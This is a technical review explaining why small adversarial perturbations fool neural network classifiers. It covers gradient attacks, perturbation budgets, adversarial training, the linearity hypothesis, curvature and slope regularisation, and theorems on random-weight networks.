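# Why Small Adversarial Perturbations Fool Neural Networks: The Explanations and Their Evidence, from Image Classifiers to Human Motion Forecasting

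## What an adversarial perturbation is and what needs explaining

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine learning model's input, chosen to make the model's output wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The best-known cases come from image recognition. The neural networks used there are long chains of simple numerical operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples. Such a network may label ordinary photographs accurately but give the wrong label, often with high confidence, to a perturbed copy that looks unchanged to a person.

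Researchers have studied the effect in deep networks since 2013 but have not agreed on its cause. Gorton and Lewis wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that "there is no consensus on the fundamental mechanism". Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still described the effect's origins as mysterious in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

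### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x, and returns K scores, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For a colour image, the numbers are the red, green and blue intensities at each pixel, usually rescaled from whole numbers between 0 and 255 to values between 0 and 1. Research on adversarial perturbations often uses three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 grey pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, with d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. ImageNet contains larger photographs, which typically enter a network with d = 150,528.

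The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0.

Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This gradient is a list of d numbers, one for each input coordinate, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate increases. One backward pass computes all d numbers, so anyone who has the weights can quickly find which way to change each pixel to raise the loss.

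### The perturbation budget

"Small" needs a number. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm. If δ is the perturbation, two norms cover most of the literature:

- the L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any one coordinate;
- the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), is the ordinary straight-line length of the change.

The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm, about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. All 3,072 colour values in an image may change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 steps has an L2 length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. The common L2 budget for the same images is 0.5, or a little over 2 steps per value if spread evenly.

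A perturbation δ succeeds against an input x with correct label y if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the model's highest-scoring class for x + δ is not y. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

Norm budgets are convenient but somewhat crude. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that defining adversarial perturbations this way assumes that a small enough change under the chosen norm does not alter the true class. They call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats, but defend their use because the problem is precisely stated and a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

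### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to look for an adversarial perturbation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference attack. For an L∞ budget, it has three steps.

1. Step uphill on the loss. Compute ∇ₓL at the current input and move every coordinate by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
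2. Clip to the budget. If any coordinate now differs from its original value by more than ε, set it back to the edge of the allowed range. Also keep every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.
3. Repeat from the new point.

In symbols, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the clipping. The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss. Against CIFAR-10 networks, Mądry and colleagues used α = 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 colour scale and started from a random point inside the budget. A colour value of 100 in the original image can then end anywhere from 92 to 108. A single step with α = ε and no random start is the fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack. For an L2 budget, the clipping shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

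The loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input, so this climb may not reach the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### Why attacks give only an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. Nobody can check every point within 8/255 of a 3,072-dimensional image, so researchers report the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because every successful attack proves that a perturbation exists, but a better attack might find perturbations that these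 attacks missed.

Mądry and colleagues found that the same network's accuracy fell as the attack got stronger. Their CIFAR-10 network, which was trained to resist attack, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty.

Errors of this kind have been large across the field. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack and used it to retest more than 50 published models. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and in all but one when they used a version that needs slightly more computation. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%.

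They also showed how plain projected gradient descent can fail. If a network assigns its answer a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change the network's answers, but on one published CIFAR-10 defence it restored the gradient and made the attack work. The adversarial examples had been there all along, and the defence had only kept the attack from finding them. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, though it too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

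### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is training on perturbed inputs chosen to defeat the current version of the model. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average, over (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images it produces. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each image against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The perturbations must be recomputed for each batch because each update changes which ones work. Seven attack steps per image add seven passes through the network to every update, so the method requires much more computation than ordinary training.

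### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in deep networks. For an image x and a chosen wrong label t, they wanted to find the smallest change r such that the network labels x + r as t and x + r is still a valid image. Because this problem is hard to solve directly, they instead minimised c‖r‖ + L(x + r, t), where the constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and reaching the wrong label. They searched over values of c and did the minimisation with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses gradients and an estimate of curvature.

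They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on both small digit classifiers and the large photograph classifiers of the day. An image altered to fool one network often also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights, and even networks trained on a separate part of the data.

They tentatively proposed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of input space, so improbable that natural data almost never land in them, yet so densely spread that one lies close to nearly every natural input. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. The 2013 paper does not name extreme nonlinearity as the cause, although that view later became associated with the early work. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy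 (2014) wrote that earlier speculative explanations had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting), and then argued for nearly the opposite.

Security researchers had already developed similar attacks on malware detectors. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used gradient descent to disguise malicious PDF files while keeping them within a maximum distance of the originals. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear classifier. The changes had to leave the malware working, but they did not have to be invisible.

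### Six facts an explanation must meet

These experiments and later ones leave six observations that any account of adversarial examples has to fit.

1. The change is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon" with a perturbation whose size per coordinate matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. At 8/255 the budget is larger but people still generally miss the change.

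2. Almost every input has one. Szegedy and colleagues had no failures among the images they tried. Salvatore and colleagues give the current version of the same result: an ordinarily trained network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for every image the network had got right.

3. Random noise of the same size does little. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which brought accuracy to zero, with random noise of standard deviation 1, which made the digits hard for a person to read and still left 51% of them correctly classified. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived how big the difference should be. Suppose the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes,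 is nearly flat close to the input. The shortest way across runs at right angles to it. A random direction in d dimensions points almost entirely along the boundary, with only about 1/√d of its length pointing across, so random noise has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case change. For ImageNet-sized inputs that is a factor of roughly 400. The same reasoning predicts a factor of √(d/m) if the attacker may choose freely within a random m-dimensional slice of the input space. In tests on four networks, with m down to a hundredth of d, the measured averages came within about 10% of that prediction. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions thus needs a change only about ten times the minimum.

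4. Adversarial examples transfer: one made for a given model tends to fool others. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on just 100 files labelled by the classifier they wanted to evade, and attacks built on the substitute worked almost as well as attacks built with full knowledge. Transfer is a tendency, however, and its strength varies. Mądry and colleagues' defended network, at 50.0% under a direct seven-step attack, kept 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy with the same defence. It kept 86.0%, nearly its clean accuracy, when they came from a copy with ordinary training.

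5. Adversarial training helps, but only in part. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control they trained on random noise of the same size, which left the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. The benefit therefore comes from choosing the perturbations adversarially, and merely blurring the training data does not supply it. Photographs have proved harder. The CIFAR-10 architecture that Mądry and colleagues brought to 45.8% robust accuracy reaches 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, against 87.3% with theirs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models published from 2018 to 2024 and found an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, with 75.28% for the best.

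6. People are mostly not fooled. Carlini and colleagues call the gap between humans and machines here "astonishingly large": on tasks where a model beats people on clean data, an attacker can often push it down to random guessing. The "mostly" is needed because people do seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they see them only briefly. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, discuss that finding and add that under normal viewing conditions the effect on people disappears.

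Almost any explanation of why classifiers are fragile predicts that small harmful changes exist. Far fewer predict that the harmful directions are so rare that noise misses them, yet are shared between networks with different starting weights and different training data.

### Three separate questions

"Why do adversarial examples exist?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one may leave the others open.

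The question of existence is why, for a trained network with fixed weights, misclassified inputs lie so close to correctly classified ones. The answer might come from the shape of the function the network computes or from the geometry of the input space, and it need not involve how the network got its weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a network with enough units can represent almost any function, including functions that stay constant in a neighbourhood of every training example. So resistant networks exist, at least on the training data, and human vision suggests that photographs can also be recognised in a resistant way. Ordinary training does not require resistance, because the loss counts errors only on the training examples themselves and not on inputs 8/255 away. Something about the data, the architecture or gradient descent must then explain why training arrives at vulnerable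 functions among all those that fit the examples.

The pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed would explain why adversarial examples exist, but if each network had its own accidental pockets, there would be no reason for two networks to fail on the same altered image. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) treat existence and transfer as two questions, and criticize older explanations for not offering a mechanism in a network's internal representations that answers both. An explanation of transfer has to identify something the models have in common, and the obvious candidates are their training data and the way they learned from it.

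## Linearity: many tiny changes that add up

Neural networks consist largely of weighted sums. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes on the total, usually after a simple further step. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a weighted sum over many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples, and that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like such sums. They offered this as an explanation for why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer between networks.

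### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where w is its list of n weights, and picks a class according to whether the score is above or below a threshold. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score as far as possible without changing any coordinate by more than ε. The terms wᵢηᵢ do not affect one another, so the attacker can maximise each separately, adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The worst change within an L∞ budget is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and it moves the score by

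w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε on each coordinate stays the same however many coordinates there are, but the shift in the score grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 coordinates. If m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the change to each coordinate moves the score by about 0.0003, and together the changes move it by 0.96. In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, a shift of that size can lower the probability of the correct class from 62% to 38%.

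Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If every coordinate changes by ε with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.017. The worst-case shift is √n times as large, here about 55 times. This assumes weights of equal size, and if the weights follow a bell curve, the factor drops to about 0.8√n, or 44. The linear account explains why networks that withstand heavy noise can fail under a much smaller, deliberately chosen change. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography" because the model responds to the signal that lines up best with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

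### From a linear score to the fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a linear function of its input, but over short distances a straight-line approximation may be good enough. For a small perturbation η,

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·∇ₓL.

The last term has the same form as w·η, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same reasoning gives η = ε·sign(∇ₓL). This choice of η is called the fast gradient sign method. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. For logistic regression, the method finds the exact worst-case perturbation. For a deep network, it works well only if the loss stays close to its linear approximation for perturbations up to size ε, so its success or failure tests the linear account.

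Goodfellow and colleagues had reason to expect the linear explanation to apply to neural networks, because many of their components are linear or nearly so. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, are linear on each side of zero. Maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, are also linear in pieces. Designers chose these components because gradient descent trains near-linear networks more easily. Even sigmoid units, which flatten out at both extremes, usually operate in the middle of their range, where they are nearly linear.

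The attack worked on almost everything they tried. A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error made 99% errors at ε = 0.25. On all ten MNIST digits, with the same budget, the results were:

| Model | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (the many-class form of logistic regression) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
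| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An ε of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 grey levels, so these changes are visible. The argument for using it is that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily. With ε = 0.1 on a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images, with 96.6% confidence in its wrong answers.

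The radial basis function network is an exception. Its units respond to how close an input is to a stored centre, so its confidence falls as the input moves away from those centres, whereas a linear score grows more extreme the further an input lies from the data. The network still got more than half the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence was almost zero on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean images. On images of random noise, where any probability above 0.5 for a digit counted as an error, its error rate was 0%, compared with 59.8% for softmax regression and 98.35% for a maxout network.

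The models in this comparison differ in more than linearity. Shallow radial basis function networks also generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with quadratic units, but every one that was non-linear enough to resist attack had high training error. They concluded that models which are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

Two other results fit the linear account. Training a maxout network on images with random noise added gave it almost no protection against attack, because the expected product of such noise with any weight vector is zero, so the noisy copies barely cover the directions that an attacker would use. In the second result, one image of a 4 was moved along the attack direction, and the network's ten class scores were plotted against ε. The curves consisted of straight pieces, and the wrong answers persisted over wide ranges of ε. If the errors lay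 in tiny, densely scattered pockets, each wrong answer would have lasted only over a narrow range.

### Shared directions and transfer

On the linear account, a perturbation needs only a large enough dot product with the gradient, so adversarial examples fill broad regions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a linear approximation of the loss to count how many mutually perpendicular directions work for one image. There can be many because k perpendicular directions can each have 1/√k of their length along the gradient, so an attacker whose L2 budget is five times the minimum can use up to 25 such directions. When more directions fool one model, it is more likely that some of them also fool another.

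Models often agree on the wrong label too. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same task. That classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, so the harmful directions are also similar.

They tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving them to two shallow models. On images that the maxout network got wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong label 54.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network did so 16.0% of the time. Those figures depend heavily on how often each shallow model made mistakes. Among the images that each shallow model also got wrong, softmax regression chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time.

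The hypothesis predicts the linear model's lead, but the other figure is harder for it to explain. With nine wrong labels available, guessing would produce agreement about 11% of the time, and a model chosen for its non-linearity agreed five times as often. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this model also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, and inferred that it has a strong linear component. Another possible explanation is that some digits are easier to turn into each other, whatever the model. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of transfer.

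"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives better evidence that networks share this weakness. The experiment averaged the answers of twelve maxout networks trained from different random seeds. An attack designed for all twelve raised the error to 91.1%, and an attack designed for only one still raised it to 87.9%. If each network had failed in its own way, averaging should have removed most of the damage.

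### Whether more inputs make things worse

The formula εmn suggests that vulnerability grows with the number of inputs, n. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score w·x can grow with n as well. If the perturbation's effect and the original score both double, the perturbation is no more able to change the classification than before.

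They checked this by training a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the training examples, to tell 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of pixels, n, by 51. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, the perturbations needed an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, and the perturbations were equally visible.

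They also built two classes of 100 × 100 images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly, so the only way to reach its boundary is to turn the right half grey, which a person would also notice. Linearity and 10,000 inputs are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay (2018), in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, adds that high dimension is not necessary either, since a two-input classifier can have the same weakness if its weights point in a bad direction. This idea became a separate theory of adversarial examples.

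Whether w·x grows as fast as the attack's effect on the score depends on how the weights relate to the images. In Tanay and Griffin's digit experiment, the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, so the pixels' contributions to the score mostly reinforced each other and w·x grew in proportion to n. If the weights are unrelated to the image and average zero, the contributions largely cancel and w·x grows only as √n. The attack's effect still grows in proportion to n, because the attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change.

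Deep networks seem to have plenty of this unhelpful weight. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that εmn grows as √n rather than n, because networks normally start training with weights that shrink as 1/√n. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. Copying pixels adds no information, and clean accuracy stayed the same, but the average ‖∇ₓL‖₁ grew roughly as √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Sufficiently strong adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, as if the network first shrank each image back to 32 pixels a side. So extra inputs make a network more vulnerable only if training leaves it sensitive to them, as ordinary training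 did here but the training of Tanay and Griffin's regularised linear classifier did not.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested whether small changes add up this way by keeping the images and the network the same and letting the attacker change only k of the n input coordinates, chosen at random. In a linear model only those k terms contribute, so success should depend on ε and k only through ε·k/n under an L∞ budget of ε, and only through ε·√(k/n) under an L2 budget. They ran projected gradient descent against networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and in each case the success curves for different values of k nearly coincided after this rescaling. An attacker limited to a random tenth of the coordinates therefore needs about 10 times the L∞ budget, but only about 3.2 times the L2 budget, to succeed as often.

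The L2 rule matches the one Fawzi and colleagues had derived from nearly flat boundaries. Because the L∞ rule is different, the test is harder to pass by luck, though the pattern partly broke down for the L1 norm, which measures a change by the sum of its absolute values. The results are good evidence that small changes to a real network's input combine much as they would in a weighted sum, but they don't explain why the sum is large enough to change the answer.

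### Steep slopes and bending

A network can become more linear near the data and harder to fool at the same time, which is the opposite of what we would expect if linearity were the fault. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the input moves, around 100 test images. After twenty more passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, using adversarial examples, an ordinarily trained network had much lower curvature and was more robust.

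Their attacks on the same pair of networks show how far the linear approximation holds. At a budget of 4/255, the fast gradient sign method left the ordinary network with 38.0% accuracy, while twenty steps of projected gradient descent left it with 0.2%. If the network were exactly linear within that budget, one step would find the worst perturbation and further steps would add nothing. The linear approximation was enough to produce errors on most images, but the stronger attack produced errors on nearly all the rest because the loss was curved. After adversarial fine-tuning, the gap between the attacks was much smaller, with accuracies of 61.0% and 56.9%.

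Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, separate the two effects. For any perturbation δ within the budget,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ₓL| + γ,

where γ is the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and its straight-line approximation. The loss can rise because the slope is steep or because the surface bends, and a network is safe if both terms are small. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the answer changes. With a slope of 1 and no bending, that takes a distance of 1. Doubling the slope halves the distance, and so does keeping the slope at 1 and adding a second derivative of 4.

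On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found γ of around 10 in networks trained against attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 with four steps or more. The highly curved loss surfaces misled gradient-based attacks that took few steps, but stronger attacks could still find adversarial examples. Later work on low-compute adversarial training still tries to prevent this failure by enforcing linearity. *SORA* (2026) describes one such method, ELLE, which picks two random points near an image and a third on the line between them, then penalises the network if the loss at the third point differs from a linear interpolation of the losses at the other two.

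Several groups have penalised slope or bending directly during training, which tests whether low values produce robustness or merely accompany it. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba penalised ‖∇ₓL‖₁ while training only on clean images (*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, 2024). The table compares each penalty with adversarial training from the same study. The attacks differ from row to row, so results are comparable only within a row.

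| What the penalty reduces | Network and data | Budget (L∞) | Robust accuracy with penalty | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Slope (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | Swin Transformer, ImageNet | 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| γ and slope (Qin and colleagues) | Wide-ResNet-28-8, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 51.1% | 48.8% |

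In the first two studies, the only ones that report it, ordinary training gave 0.0% robust accuracy. The slope result is the most informative because that penalty never involves a perturbed image, yet it recovers 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 77.8%, about the same as with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured existing models. For one Swin Transformer design, the average ‖∇ₓL‖₁ was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training.

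However, their method depended on smooth units. Under the slope penalty, a ResNet-50 with ReLUs reached only 6.8% robust accuracy, compared with 30.0% after they replaced the ReLUs with GELUs, a rounded version. They attribute the difference to the ReLU's corner, where the gradient jumps and is hard to control during training. A small slope at the image also doesn't guarantee robustness if the slope changes quickly nearby. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) therefore derives its guarantees from both a small gradient and a limit on how abruptly the function can change.

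The phrase "too linear" makes these findings seem to conflict with the original argument more than they do. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a purely linear model, unlike a deep network, cannot stay constant around each training example and also give different answers to different examples. A resistant classifier's output has to stay nearly constant within a distance ε of each image and then change somewhere between the classes. Such a function is strongly non-linear over the whole input space, but within ε of each image it is close to linear with a gentle slope. A steep slope within that distance, often combined with curvature, makes a network vulnerable.

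Measurements from 2026 mostly support treating slope and linearity separately. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one attack step to the next. The change was similar in adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracy. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, analysed a robustness certificate that uses curvature but omits slope. The certificate's formula underestimated one increase in the loss by a factor of more than 210, even at a perfect minimum of the training loss, where the slopes cancel out across the dataset but need not be zero for each example.

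Making a network's components more linear does not always improve robustness either. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature of the activation functions and trained each version adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy peaked when the activation function's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side. They suggest that with less curvature, the network cannot represent a complex enough function. Each setting had only one training run, and they measured flatness with respect to the weights rather than the input, so the result provides little direct evidence about γ. It is consistent with the view that a classifier must be flat near the data and able to change sharply elsewhere.

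None of this explains why the gradients are large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noticed that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images, and that the gap widened with image size. They suggest that away from the training examples, a network's gradients may return towards what they were at the start, when its weights were random.

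## Proofs for random and gradient-trained networks

Before training, a network's weights are random, usually drawn independently from a bell curve. No data has shaped them, so the network cannot have overfitted. If tiny perturbations already change its answer, then neither the training data nor overfitting can be the whole cause of adversarial examples. Independent random weights are also much easier to analyse than trained ones.

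*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gives another reason to study networks with random weights. Some earlier theorems attribute adversarial examples to the distribution of inputs, and apply to every classifier for those inputs. Theorems about random weights hold for any input distribution, including those for which a resistant classifier exists. Human vision suggests that one exists for photographs.

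A random network's inputs have no correct labels, so these theorems define adversarial perturbations without them. The network has a single output f(x), and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. A perturbation δ is adversarial if adding it to x flips the sign and δ has a much smaller L2 norm than x.

### Why one small step is enough

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give the clearest version of the argument. Their network has d inputs and k hidden units:

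f(x) = (1/√k) · Σⱼ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x).

Each coordinate of wⱼ is random with variance 1/d, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is the activation function. The input has length √d, as it would if its coordinates were around 1 in size. Three facts then hold with high probability.

1. The output is of order one. Each wⱼ·x follows a bell curve with variance 1. The k terms have random signs, so their sum grows only as √k, and the factor 1/√k cancels that growth.
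2. The gradient ∇f(x) also has a length of order one, by the same reasoning.
3. The gradient changes slowly. For a smooth ψ, moving the input a distance R changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is negligible until R approaches √d.

The network is therefore almost linear at distances well below √d. A step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ along the gradient, in the direction that moves the output toward zero, makes the output about zero, and a slightly longer step flips its sign. Both |f(x)| and ‖∇f(x)‖ are of order one, so the step length stays roughly constant as d grows.

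With ReLUs, the output and the gradient's length are both typically about 0.7, so the step's length is typically about 1. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so the input's length is √d ≈ 55 and the step is less than 2% of that. If the colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, this amounts to a change of about 1/255 per value.

The output is small because a random network's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. A gradient of length 0.7 pointing along x would give an output of about 39, but with weights unrelated to x, the terms of this dot product mostly cancel and the output stays below 1. The same cancellation kept the score w·x small in the linear case when the weights were unrelated to the image.

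ReLUs complicate the third fact, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues handle this by bounding how many units switch. In 3,072 dimensions, a step of length 1 in a typical direction switches fewer than 1% of the units, so the gradient barely changes.

They also tested the prediction on 10,000 combinations of a random network and a random input. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a gradient step flipped the sign every time. The same was true of deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, but only at larger sizes.

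### How far the random-weight theorems reach

Daniely and Schacham proved their theorem for fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as d grows, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The narrowing keeps the gradient from vanishing, because the units that stay active in one layer are enough to move the next layer in any direction. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the result also holds without the narrowing and for convolutional networks.

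Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single gradient step can replace the gradual path and that the layers need not narrow, but only for two-layer networks. With smooth activations, their result holds for any number of hidden units that is subexponential in d. With ReLUs, the number must lie between about d·log²d and exp(d^0.24).

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. Their proof requires only that the narrowest layer be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. The perturbation is still proportional to ‖x‖/√d, but the constant in the bound grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function and has no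 nearby decision boundary.

These width conditions left open whether extremely wide networks are safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled that out for fully connected networks by proving a similar result for any width and almost any activation function. Their proof requires the network to be almost linear only along the gradient, the direction the attack uses, whereas earlier proofs required this in every direction around x.

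Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The repeated weights are not independent, so the earlier proofs do not apply. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a symmetry argument instead. The values at one position, called channels, form a vector, and rotating all these vectors together leaves a random first layer statistically unchanged. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), then the network's output is positive for half of the rotated versions of x and negative for the other half. In high dimensions, nearly every rotated version lies close to one that gives the opposite sign.

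In this version, only the first layer has to be random, and the later layers can have any weights chosen independently of it. But the proof gives no method for finding the perturbation. The guarantee on its distance is also weaker, because in the worst case the distance shrinks as the number of channels grows rather than as the total number of inputs grows.

Daniely and Mehalel (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026) proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of a random convolutional network's output. If most input values are not close to zero, that length is about ‖x‖/√N, where N is the number of positions times the number of channels. This is essentially the smallest distance possible, because even a random linear function typically needs a step that long.

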